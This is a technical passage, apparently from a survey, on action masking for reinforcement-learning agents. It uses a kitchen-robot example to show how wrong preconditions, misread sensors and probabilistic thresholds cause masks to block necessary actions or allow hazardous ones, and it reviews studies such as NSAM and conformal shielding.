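The monitor has to be independent of the mask. If both rely on the scale under the hob, a heavy spoon in the kettle causes the same error in both. The monitor also has to react in time, which it can do when a kettle heats up gradually but not when the robot has just dropped a knife.

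Adding a monitor doesn't correct the policy. In the thermometer example, the robot earns its point at 100 °C, before the monitor closes the valve, so training would still favour the dry kettle, and the kitchen's safety would depend on the sensor every time. The engineers should therefore withhold the reward until the monitor has had time to react, and subtract points whenever the monitor closes the valve. They should also log each closure with the mask. If the mask allowed the action that led to the closure, the model may lack a precondition, or the robot may have misread the state.

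### State constraints

Designers can also build a constraint such as "the hob is off or the kettle has water" into the software, instead of relying only on the preconditions that follow from it. Before allowing an action, the software uses the planning model to predict the next state and checks that this state satisfies the constraint.

In s₁, `light_hob` would make `lit` true while `has_water` stays false, so the predicted state breaks the constraint. The software blocks the action even though `has_water` is missing from its preconditions. The same constraint applies to every action in the model. If someone later adds an action `empty_kettle`, which makes `has_water` false, the software blocks it whenever the hob is lit. With preconditions alone, the modeller would have to remember to add "not `lit`" to the new action's preconditions.

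This check depends on the listed effects instead of the listed preconditions. If the modeller forgets that `empty_kettle` makes `has_water` false, the predicted state looks safe and the software allows the action. *Text2World* counted 26 deficient or incorrect effects and 27 such preconditions, which suggests that effects are no more reliable. Using both gives some protection because an accident then requires an error in each, but one misunderstanding of the domain could cause both errors. The check also predicts only one step ahead, so it would not stop the robot from leaving a full kettle on a lit hob.

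A constraint with a missing precondition can teach the grounding network false readings if the software also uses that constraint for training. Han and colleagues train their grounding network to agree with labels that show whether an action led to a forbidden state. Suppose `has_water` is missing, so `light_hob` has only the precondition `on_hob`. When the robot lights the hob under a dry kettle, the training label implies that `on_hob` was false. Training then pushes the network to classify an empty kettle on the hob as being off it. The mask may start blocking the hazardous action, but only because the robot misreads the kettle's position, and any other action that depends on `on_hob` would use the same false reading. Han and colleagues did not test this case and leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work.

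## Necessary actions removed by excess preconditions

If an excess precondition blocks an action the robot needs, the robot has to reach its goal by a worse route or can't reach it at all. In an emergency, the blocked action may be the one that would have prevented an accident.

### The size of the loss

Let V\*(s) be the highest return the robot can earn from state s without a mask, and Q\*(s,a) the highest return it can earn if it starts with action a. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) is the shortfall of a, meaning how much worse it is than the best action in s. If V_m is the return of the best masked policy, then

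V\*(s₀) − V_m(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ))]

The expectation is over the states and actions that occur when the robot follows the masked policy. This is a form of the performance difference lemma. It follows from replacing Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) with the expected value of rₜ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁). Each step then contributes γᵗV\*(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V\*(sₜ₊₁) and a discounted reward with a minus sign. The value terms cancel between consecutive steps, leaving V\*(s₀), and the reward terms sum to −V_m(s₀) in expectation.

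Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table in the next room. The trip takes 3 steps through a doorway or 9 steps through the hall. The robot earns 1 point for handing over the cup once it arrives, and γ is 0.95, so the short route is worth 0.95³ = 0.857. If the modeller adds a precondition that the gripper must be empty to use the doorway, the mask blocks the doorway while the robot holds the cup. The robot then has to go through the hall, and the value falls to 0.95⁹ = 0.630. If there is no hall, the robot never delivers the cup and the value is 0.

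The two routes form a loop, so an unmasked robot that had started towards the hall could still turn back and use the doorway. The formula therefore spreads the loss over three steps:

| Step towards the hall | V\* before the step | Q\* of the step | Discounted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.774 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.068 |
| 4 to 9 | rising | equal to V\* | 0 |

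The shortfalls add up to 0.857 − 0.630 = 0.227. In steps 2 and 3, the mask allows the robot to turn back, but turning back is pointless because the doorway is closed to it. A loss can therefore appear in states where every mask entry is correct.

One can also apply the lemma in the other direction, by following the best unmasked policy and adding up how much each of its actions gains over the best masked policy. Allowed actions can't gain anything, so the whole 0.227 comes from the doorway. This calculation identifies the faulty entry, but it requires sending the robot through the doorway, in reality or in a simulator.

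### Why training doesn't reveal the error

The masked robot never takes a cup through the doorway, so it collects no data on that action, and the action's logit gets no gradient. More training only makes the robot better at using the hall. Its learning curve levels off at 0.630, just as it would if 0.630 were the best possible result, and the log contains no accident to investigate.

A missing precondition produces evidence when the robot tries the action and it fails, though the failure may do damage, such as burning out a kettle. *GLIB* (2020) makes a similar distinction for an agent that sets itself goals and plans towards them to improve its model. A plan that fails because the model is faulty provides useful data. The serious problem is a model that yields no plan when one exists. After a number of failed attempts to find a plan, the agent takes a random action. This doesn't help a masked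 robot, because the mask also restricts its random actions.

Learning a model from recordings can introduce excess preconditions. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) presents a method whose plans are guaranteed to work, but a solvable problem may have no solution in the learned model. The algorithm of Mordoch and colleagues is similarly cautious and keeps every condition that was true in all recorded uses of an action. If it learns from 200 recordings of people boiling water, all of whom turned off the hob after the water had boiled, it will make `boiled` a precondition of `turn_off`.

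One recording of somebody turning off the hob before the water boils would correct the excess precondition, but the masked robot can't produce one because the mask allows `turn_off` only after boiling. If engineers later add the robot's own logs to the data, the logs will seem to confirm the error.

Engineers can check recordings of people doing the task for steps that the mask would have blocked. This doesn't help if the precondition model was learned from the same recordings. A more general test is to train a second agent without the mask in a simulator and compare the two agents' returns.

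### Masks in operations research

Stappert and colleagues made this comparison in three simulated operations research tasks. Their masks encode which actions are invalid, which are provably optimal, and which follow a rule of thumb.

In the paint shop, cars arrive in a random order of colours. The agent stores them in lanes and retrieves them so that the painters change colour as seldom as possible. One of the agent's four masks blocks invalid moves. Two others enforce provably optimal moves whenever these are available. For example, *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) proves that it is optimal to retrieve a car of the colour the painters are already using. The fourth enforces the rule of thumb of storing a car behind another of the same colour.

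With eight lanes of eight cars, the agent with all four masks needed about half as many colour changes as the agent with none, but the difference was almost negligible with two lanes of two cars. The masks also sped up learning. In a task with ten colours and four lanes of four cars, the unmasked agent earned positive rewards only after 500,000 steps, while an agent with only invalid moves masked earned them from the first episode.

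Even correct masks can block too much when combined. In some states, one paint shop mask allows only a retrieval and another allows only a storage move, so applying both would block every action. Stappert and colleagues instead rank these masks and apply the second only in states where the first blocks nothing.

In the second task, a company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 in every quarter-hour of a day. The agent can turn off the air conditioning at most three times a day. The mask allows "off" only if the forecast load reaches a threshold. The table gives the share of 100 test days on which the agent stayed below the limit.

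| Forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An agent that chooses "on" or "off" at random uses up its three chances within an hour and a half on average. This probably explains why the unmasked agent never learned the task, since its only reward comes at the end of the day. The strictest mask did best, but its threshold is still just below the limit. A threshold of 1.30, which the study did not test, would block "off" at a load of 1.27, and the company would have to pay for exceeding the limit.

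In the third task, a mask harms performance. The agent orders stock for a warehouse and pays for unsold items and lost sales. A common rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allows only orders within 10 items of the amount this rule gives, and the other allows only orders at least that large. The table gives the average cost.

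| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The rule gets closer to the best policy as lost sales become more expensive. The masks reduced costs by 2% to 5% when a lost sale cost 4, but raised them by up to 16% when it cost 1. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

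Stappert and colleagues warn that masks based on imperfect rules can prevent an agent from exploring better actions, and suggest research on masks that adjust as the agent learns. In the warehouse, only the unmasked agent's results showed that the rule was costing money.

### Other evidence on restrictive masks

Experiments that deliberately add wrong preconditions seem rare. The mask predictor of Zabounidis and colleagues provides some related evidence. With the standard training loss, replacing the true mask with the predicted one lowered the return in Craftax for the two weaker network designs, from 24.6 to 13.7 for one and from 39.2 to 27.5 for the other. These figures don't separate the effect of wrongly blocked actions from that of wrongly allowed ones. Zabounidis and colleagues expect errors on common actions, such as movement, to matter little and errors on rare but necessary actions,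 such as descending a staircase, to matter a lot.

A strict mask can still leave the agent all the actions it needs. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) compared drones trained with no mask and with three different masks, and found that more masking improved both performance and safety. With one of the weaker masks, the drones learned to avoid most crashes fairly quickly, but 10% to 20% of their flights still ended in a crash throughout training. Some unmasked drones never took off, so they stayed safe but did not complete the task. The study had only three training runs for each mask.

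### Correcting the mask after training

Suppose an engineer corrects the error and lets the robot carry cups through the doorway. The doorway's probability now depends on a logit that no update has trained in this situation. If that logit is 0 and the logit for the hall has risen to 6, the robot will choose the doorway about once in 400 attempts. If the software always takes the most probable action, the robot will never choose the doorway.

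In Q-learning, if the untrained estimate for the doorway is too high, the robot tries the doorway and corrects the estimate, but if it is too low, the robot ignores the doorway unless it explores.

The agent may also choose a newly allowed action too often. A robot trained with the faulty `turn_off` precondition has learned to turn off the hob once the water boils, but masked training can also raise the action's logit in states where the mask blocks it. When the engineer removes `boiled` from the precondition, the robot may start turning off the hob while the water is still cold. When Huang and Ontañón removed a correct mask, their agents chose many of the actions it had blocked.

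Stappert and colleagues suggest that businesses can correct a trained policy by applying a new mask, without retraining. This is reasonable when the new mask blocks more actions, provided the policy can cope with the remaining ones. If the new mask allows actions that the old one blocked, the policy needs further training with enough exploration to try them. The study tested neither kind of correction.

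Some masking methods would make the effects of a wrong mask harder to undo. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) assign jobs to machines that may break down, using masks derived from a Petri net. This is a diagram in which tokens represent jobs and resources, and transitions move the tokens when certain conditions are met. One of their two methods overrides the probabilities of invalid actions. The other trains the network to make invalid actions less likely, so that it doesn't depend on an outside mask indefinitely. If the mask wrongly excluded a necessary action, this second method would teach the network to avoid that action, and the network would have to unlearn this after the mask was corrected.

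### When the robot cannot turn off the hob

In state s₃, a kettle of water is heating on the lit hob and the door is open. The correct mask is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), but if `turn_off` also requires `boiled`, the mask is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If a tea towel next to the burner then catches fire, the robot can't turn off the gas. It can only add water to the kettle, put the kettle where it already is, or light the hob that is already burning. It can't leave either, because the correct precondition "not `lit`" blocks leaving while the hob is on.

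A litre of water at 20 °C takes about five and a half minutes to boil with 1 kW of heat reaching it, and longer if the robot tops up the kettle in the meantime. The mask is still sound by the definition used so far, because it prevents any flame under an empty kettle. The software reports no error because three actions remain available.

The learned precondition captures when an action is useful rather than when it is permissible. Boiling is a good reason to turn off the hob, but it isn't a requirement. This error is especially risky with Oswald and colleagues' enforcer, which takes such actions automatically instead of leaving them to the policy. `boiled` is a sensible trigger for `turn_off` in normal use, but the robot then cannot turn off the hob earlier, so designers would need a separate condition for emergencies.

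With continuous actions, a mask can remove a robot's stop action because of the shape of the allowed region. The masks of Stolz and colleagues require a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. Suppose the gas valve must be either closed or at least 30% open, because a weaker flame could go out and let gas escape. These settings don't form a convex region, and the largest convex part runs from 30% to 100%, so a mask based on it would prevent the robot from closing the valve.

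### Exempting stop and recovery actions

Designers can list a few stop and recovery actions and exempt them from conditions that only describe normal use. In the kitchen, `turn_off` would keep `lit` as its only precondition, regardless of any other conditions inferred from the recordings. A person's command to turn off the hob should also bypass the mask, because a faulty precondition would otherwise block it.

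Stop and recovery actions can also be hazardous. `fill` seems like the way to recover when a kettle has boiled dry, but cold water in an overheated kettle can turn to steam at once and scald somebody. A robot that stops moving may leave its arm over a flame. Designers therefore have to examine each action separately. They can drop conditions such as `boiled`, which only reflect when people usually take the action, and keep those that describe a known hazard.

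In some states every available action is hazardous, including doing nothing. A binary mask can't represent that a dangerous action is still better than, for example, letting a fire spread. The designer would have to rank the actions by expected harm or leave the decision to a person.

An exemption can also slow learning. In the electricity task, "off" is a kind of stop action, and the agents learned nothing when they could use it freely. But that task allows only three uses a day, whereas the kitchen robot can relight the hob after turning it off unnecessarily, so it would lose little more than time from an exemption for `turn_off`.

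Allowing `turn_off` doesn't ensure that the robot will use it. A policy that has never encountered a burning towel may give the action a low probability. An independent monitor, such as a smoke detector that closes the gas valve, would be more reliable.

### Penalties and trials instead of blocking

If a precondition is doubtful, designers can penalise violations instead of blocking them. With a penalty of 0.1 for carrying a cup through the doorway, the short route is worth 0.857 − 0.1 = 0.757. The hall is worth 0.630, so the best policy still uses the doorway. The log then contains many violations but no damage, which suggests that the precondition is unnecessary. With a penalty above 0.227, the best policy uses the hall, but the robot may still have tried the doorway during training.

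A penalty would be too lenient for `has_water`, because each violation could destroy a kettle. Penalties are therefore better suited to preconditions whose violation does little damage.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) also leaves every action available. It divides the reward into parts, such as one for lying in a game, and gives each part a weight that designers can change after training. When the researchers set the weight for lying to 1, the agent lied up to 70% of the time, and its win rate changed little. Adjusting a weight can therefore change the agent's behaviour without retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids a particular action.

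An agent can also test doubtful actions. In the model of Reboul and colleagues, d numbers describe each combination of state and action. An unknown weighted sum of these numbers is positive if the action is valid and negative if it isn't, and the agent learns the exact sum after each attempt. If it avoids every action it can already infer is invalid, it makes at most d mistakes. A mistake ends the run, so the agent loses at most H points per mistake in runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. With 16 numbers and runs of ten steps, the total loss is at most 160 points, however long the agent trains, but an excess precondition that blocks a needed action reduces the agent's reward in every run.

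Reboul and colleagues further reduce the loss from testing by planning when to test. An optimistic agent tries an unknown action right away if it might lead to the highest reward, and if the action fails, the agent loses the whole run. With their second algorithm, the agent can first follow a route known to be valid, collect most of the reward and test an action at the end, if the test gives the same information there. The kitchen robot could similarly test `turn_off` with cold water after it has served the last cup of the day.

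Such tests are acceptable only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage. `turn_off` meets this condition, but lighting the hob under an empty kettle does not. The limit of d mistakes also depends on exact feedback, which a real robot with noisy sensors may not get.

A planning model can also guide an agent without blocking any actions. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) extracts subgoals from an inaccurate model and rewards the agent for reaching them. In *SPOTTER* (2020), the agent relies on planning until its model no longer matches the environment. It then explores by reinforcement learning, and the software adds new actions to the model with the preconditions under which they work. In s₃, the faulty kitchen model offers no way to turn off the hob before the water boils, so such an agent could discover by exploring that the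 knob works at any temperature. It would have to discover this before a fire starts, and `turn_off` would have to be unmasked.

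## Correct preconditions checked against a misread state

Even if every precondition in the kitchen model is correct, the mask can still be wrong, because the software evaluates the preconditions on truth values from the grounding step, some of which may be incorrect. A misread predicate can make the mask allow an action it should block, as a missing precondition does, or block one it should allow, as an excess precondition does.

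### Causes of misreadings

Many predicates are thresholds on continuous measurements. In the robot-arm task of Oswald and colleagues, the gripper counts as "at the block" when it is above the block and the horizontal distance between them is below a set limit. The kitchen software could ground `has_water` in a similar way. Suppose the empty kettle weighs 900 g, the scale's readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 g, and the software sets `has_water` to true above 1,000 g. The predicate is then wrongly true for an empty kettle in 2.3% of readings, and wrongly false for a kettle holding 200 g of water equally often. Raising the threshold to 1,050 g cuts the false positives to 0.1% but increases the false negatives to 16%.

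Software can misread a predicate when the relevant object is out of view. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies reward machines, which track an agent's progress through a task and assign rewards according to which predicates are true. In one of its grid worlds, a car with only a forward-facing camera gets a delayed penalty for running a red light, but it can't see the light when it enters the junction in reverse. Agents whose software rounded every prediction to true or false often learned to reverse through the red light because this was faster. A robot with masked actions has the same incentive if it can earn its reward sooner from a position where the software misreads a predicate.

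Another cause is the planner's convention that any statement not listed in a state is false. This works when the planner has complete information, but on a robot it turns a missing reading into a negative one. If the flame detector fails, `lit` is absent from L(s) and the mask treats the hob as off.

Readings also go out of date. If people empty the kettle once every five hours on average, a ten-minute-old reading of a full kettle is wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 0.006% for a reading one second old.

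### How one error rate produces both failures

In state s₃, where water is heating on the lit hob, the correct mask is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). If the detector misses the flame, the mask becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). This one misread predicate wrongly prevents the robot from turning off the hob and allows it to leave the kitchen with the gas burning.

The two failures also occur when the mask checks a single action in different states. Suppose an action has five conditions, and the software reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. If all five conditions are true, the mask allows the action only when all five readings are correct, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. If exactly one condition is false, the mask wrongly allows the action when the software misreads that condition and reads the other four correctly, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 1.8%.

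| Number of conditions | Mask allows a truly applicable action | Mask allows an action with one false condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 1.7% |

Longer preconditions therefore make wrong blocking much more common and hardly reduce wrong permission.

These rates apply at every step. If errors are independent over time, an action that the mask wrongly blocks is usually available again one step later, but the chance of wrongly allowing an action at least once grows with each check. For an action with one false condition out of five, that chance is 61% over 50 checks. A wrongly allowed action can cause harm only if the robot also chooses it.

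A sensor's accuracy doesn't tell an engineer how far to trust a particular reading. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a machine after a positive reading is

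(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

Most cells have no machine, so about a third of the positive readings are false. Similarly, if the kettle is empty in 90% of checks and the software reads `has_water` correctly 98% of the time, a reading of "water" is correct 84.5% of the time.

### Correlated errors

The figures for five conditions assume independent errors, but one fault often affects several readings. If steam on the camera makes the software misread all five conditions together in 2% of checks, the mask allows an applicable action 98% of the time, compared with 90.4% for independent errors. But correlated errors can make the mask much more likely to allow an action with several false conditions. If two of the five conditions are false, independent errors let the action through in 0.04% of checks. A single fault that makes both look true can raise that rate to 2%,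 about 50 times as high.

This could happen in the kitchen if the software derived both `on_hob` and `has_water` from the scale. A heavy saucepan would register as a full kettle, and the mask would allow the robot to light the hob even though both conditions were false.

Errors can also persist over time. A heavy spoon in the empty kettle adds the same weight to every reading, so the majority of three readings is wrong too. If the scale's errors were independent, taking the majority would reduce a 2% error rate to 0.12%.

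In an example from Li and colleagues, a mining robot's software assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain cell containing gold. It treats each dig there as an independent chance, so its estimated probability of having collected gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true probability remains 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. Agents trained with these estimates learned to dig in the same cell repeatedly. In another task, agents that had to clean a kitchen often stayed in the hallway while the estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

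Li and colleagues got better results by training a network to predict the reward machine's state directly from whole histories. An agent using these predictions performed about as well as one given the true predicate values. They trained the network on 2,000 labelled episodes for each of their three larger tasks, and they warn that it could do badly where important events are too rare to learn from.

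Predicates can also depend on each other within a single state. Suppose the software can't tell whether the robot's only kettle is on the hob and empty or on the worktop and full, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. `on_hob` and `has_water` each have a probability of 0.5, and multiplying them gives a probability of 0.25 that `light_hob` is applicable. The true probability is zero, because neither possibility satisfies both conditions. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) stresses that independence is a modelling choice, and that other models can represent such dependencies.

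### Negated conditions and unknown values

A negated condition reverses the effect of a misreading. If the software misses a flame, it wrongly blocks `turn_off`, which requires `lit`, and wrongly allows `leave_kitchen`, which requires "not `lit`". Engineers therefore have to check how each action uses the predicate before they can call a sensor setting cautious.

A third truth value, "unknown", lets the software distinguish a missing reading from a negative one. The negation of an unknown statement is also unknown. A conjunction is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise. The mask still has to output 0 or 1, so the designer has to decide what to do with an unknown precondition. A cautious mask blocks every action not known to be allowed, and a permissive mask allows every action not known to be forbidden. With the door open, the mask entries are:

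| Reading of `lit` | `turn_off` | `leave_kitchen` |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 |
| false | 0 | 1 |
| missing, with missing values set to false | 0 | 1 |
| unknown, cautious mask | 0 | 0 |
| unknown, permissive mask | 1 | 1 |

None of the last three rows is right for both actions, so designers should choose separately for each action. When `lit` is unknown, the mask should allow `turn_off`, because turning off a hob that is already off does no harm, but block `leave_kitchen`, because a flame might be burning.

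The software can keep a set of possible states instead of marking single predicates as unknown. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) allow an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. For example, if the scale can't distinguish s₁ from s₂, the mask blocks `light_hob` because the kettle may be empty. They build the set by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability.

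They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. A network assigns each camera image to one of 15 states, which combine the robot's distance from the line with its heading. They built sets with confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher confidence reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but it produced larger sets, so the robot more often got stuck with no allowed action. The robot completed more runs at 95% than with ordinary perception, but fewer at the higher levels.

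The chosen probability holds only if the labelled examples resemble the states the robot meets in use, but the filter changes which states the robot visits. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a formal safety guarantee under imperfect perception to future work.

### Neuro-symbolic Action Masking

A learned grounding step usually needs images labeled for each predicate, and these labels take a lot of work to produce. Han and colleagues avoid them in Neuro-symbolic Action Masking (NSAM). The designer provides the predicates, the preconditions and a domain constraint on which states are permitted. The agent has to learn which predicates are true in each state it observes.

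The software first compiles the constraint into a Boolean circuit that outputs 0 for every combination of truth values that breaks the constraint. In the paper's small example, the constraint on three statements is "p₁ and p₂ have the same value, or p₃ is true", which excludes two of the eight combinations. A neural network then uses the agent's observation, an image or vector, to set probabilities on the inputs of the circuit's OR gates, and these determine a probability for each remaining combination. Compiling the circuit can take a long time, because its size can grow exponentially with the number of statements and constraints, but the software does this only once.

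After each step, the software records a label y. It is 1 if the states before and after the action both satisfy the constraint, and 0 otherwise. For the action taken, the software adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which its precondition is true. With P for this sum, the training loss is

−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

If the network gives the precondition a probability of 0.9 and the action leads to a violation, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. The software retrains the network every 1,000 steps. The mask uses only the most likely combination.

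Han and colleagues tested NSAM on 16 tasks in four puzzle domains, with five random seeds, and compared it with several methods, including unmasked PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The violation rate is the share of training episodes with at least one violation. Each range in the table covers four tasks.

| Domain | NSAM | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.1–4.3% | 14.9–100% |
| Queens on a chessboard | 1.1–2.3% | 99.8–100% |
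| Graph colouring | 0.2–0.7% | 98.6–100% |
| Sudoku from images | 0.6–6.1% | 60.0–100% |

NSAM's violation rate was higher early in training, before the network had learned to read the state, then fell quickly to almost zero. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable.

These rates don't count actions that the mask wrongly blocked. On the 5×5 board, NSAM's final reward was 2.7 when the agent received the digits as a vector but only 0.8 when it received images. Wrongly blocked actions may explain part of the difference, although learning from images is also harder for the policy.

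NSAM uses violations to learn which actions are forbidden. A wrong digit in a puzzle does no harm, but in a real kitchen every label of 0 for `light_hob` could mean a ruined kettle. At the rates in the table, between 10 and 610 of every 10,000 training runs would include a violation. Engineers would have to train the grounding step in a simulator or with expendable equipment.

Labels can instead come from ordinary use. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) trains an image classifier on partial labels derived from the preconditions and effects of actions. When a person lights the hob correctly, `on_hob` and `has_water` must have been true beforehand and `lit` must be true afterwards. Nobody has to damage a kettle, but no action in the kitchen model requires or produces an empty one, so the classifier would never get a label for "no water". Somebody would have to add those examples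 by hand.

A label for a whole action also doesn't show which predicate was false. The network could swap the meanings of `on_hob` and `has_water` and still predict correctly when `light_hob` is applicable, because that action requires both. If the engineers later added an action `lift_kettle` that requires only `on_hob`, the mask would check for water instead. Researchers call this error a reasoning shortcut. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that treats symbols as independent can't represent uncertainty about certain combinations of them, so its predictions can't reflect that it may have learned a shortcut. NSAM's circuit can represent dependent symbols, but the mask uses only the most likely combination and discards the remaining uncertainty.

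The circuit causes a different problem if the constraint rules out states that are dangerous but possible. With the constraint "the hob is off or the kettle has water", a dry kettle on a lit hob gets a probability of zero, even when it is in front of the camera, so the software has to misread the scene. If it classifies the hob as off, the mask blocks `turn_off` while the hob is still lit. Designers would need one constraint for impossible states, which the circuit can exclude, and another for forbidden states, which it must still recognise.

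### Masking on probabilities

The most likely state can be a poor basis for a mask. Suppose the software considers three states possible:

| State of the kettle | Probability | `light_hob` applicable |
|---|---|---|
| on the hob, with water | 0.40 | yes |
| on the hob, empty | 0.35 | no |
| off the hob, empty | 0.25 | no |

The first state is the most likely, so NSAM's rule would allow `light_hob`. But its precondition is probably false, because the states in which it is true have a total probability of 0.40. NSAM already computes this sum for training, so its software could compare it with a threshold when building the mask.

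The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the precondition is true, C₁ the cost of taking the action when it is false, and C₀ the cost of blocking the action when it is true. Allowing the action has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)C₁ < pC₀, which means

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₀)

With invented costs, this gives very different thresholds for three of the robot's actions:

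| Action | Cost of a wrong 1 | Cost of a wrong 0 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| `light_hob` | 20 | 1 | 0.952 |
| `pour` | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| `turn_off` | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0005 |

The mask allows `turn_off` unless the software estimates that the hob is almost certainly off, and allows `light_hob` only if it estimates that the kettle is almost certainly on the hob with water in it. A threshold of 0.952 is hard to meet for long preconditions. If an action has five independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.98, their product is 0.904 and the mask blocks the action every time.

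When a sensor reports only yes or no, a threshold can end up allowing an action after every positive reading or never allowing it. In the kitchen where the kettle is usually empty, a reading of "water" gave a 0.845 probability that the kettle held water. Even if `on_hob` is certain, a threshold of 0.952 blocks `light_hob` after every reading, so the robot never boils water. A threshold of 0.8 allows it after every positive reading. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) reports the same behaviour in its experiments, where thresholding worked perfectly or not at all. A second, independent sensor with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 0.996 when both report water. This could be a camera looking into the kettle, since a spoon would not mislead it in the same way as the scale.

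Thresholds also depend on realistic probabilities. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken et al., 2024) proves that common training objectives make networks overconfident when they treat symbols as independent. Such a network might report 0.99 when it is right only 90% of the time, and the mask would then allow `light_hob` too often. Engineers can test for this by checking, on separate labelled images, how often the network is right when it reports a given probability. An average over all states isn't enough. In the experiments in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), thresholding worked well when errors were small in every state, but failed whenever an error in any state was large enough to cross the threshold.

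*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1, so it needs no threshold. It proves that the resulting policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the safety model, but that policy may still be dangerous. Suppose the policy gives `light_hob` a probability of 0.8 and `fill` 0.2. If lighting the hob is safe with a probability of 0.5 and filling is certain to be safe, the robot lights the hob two times out of three.

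Yang and colleagues tested their method in two grid games and a car-racing game. They compared it, including its training penalty for unsafe policies, with a shield that rounds sensor readings to 0 or 1, and concluded that rounding harms safety even with sensors more than 99% accurate. But their method had 24.5% fewer violations than the rounding shield when the sensors were noisy and 25.7% fewer when they were perfect. Rounding doesn't change perfect readings, so most of the advantage probably came from other differences between the methods.

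In Han and colleagues' comparison, this method violated constraints in 5.9% to 98.2% of training episodes. NSAM had a lower rate in all 16 tasks, although it rounds to a single state. One likely reason is that a weighted policy keeps a small chance of a forbidden move at every step, and one such move makes the whole episode count as a violation.

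## Building masks when the preconditions are uncertain

A modeller may only suspect that lighting the hob requires an open door, but the mask still has to give `light_hob` a 0 or a 1 at every step. The software can treat the doubtful condition as required or as unnecessary, or look for evidence in recordings and the robot's own attempts.

### Models with marked gaps

Nguyen and colleagues let a modeller add "possible preconditions" to an action's certain ones. Each possible precondition has a weight between 0 and 1, the modeller's estimate of the probability that the action requires it, with a default of 1/2. Any subset of the possible preconditions may be real, so K of them give 2ᴷ candidate models.

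Suppose the modeller is certain that `light_hob` requires `on_hob`, gives `has_water` a weight of 0.9 and, thinking of ventilation, gives `door_open` a weight of 0.2. With K = 2 uncertain conditions, there are four candidate precondition sets, all of which include `on_hob`. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that `light_hob` also requires `has_water` but not `door_open` is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability is 0.18 that it requires both uncertain conditions, 0.08 that it requires neither and 0.02 that it requires only `door_open` of the two.

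A cautious mask allows `light_hob` only where all four candidates allow it, and a permissive mask allows it where at least one does. With the kettle on the hob, the entries are:

| `has_water` | `door_open` | Probability that `light_hob` is applicable | Cautious mask | Permissive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
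| false | false | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

The software doesn't have to list the candidates to compute these masks. The cautious mask requires every marked condition, and the permissive mask ignores them all. The probability is the product of (1 − weight) over the marked conditions that are false. Twenty marked conditions would give more than a million candidate models, but each mask entry would still take at most 20 multiplications.

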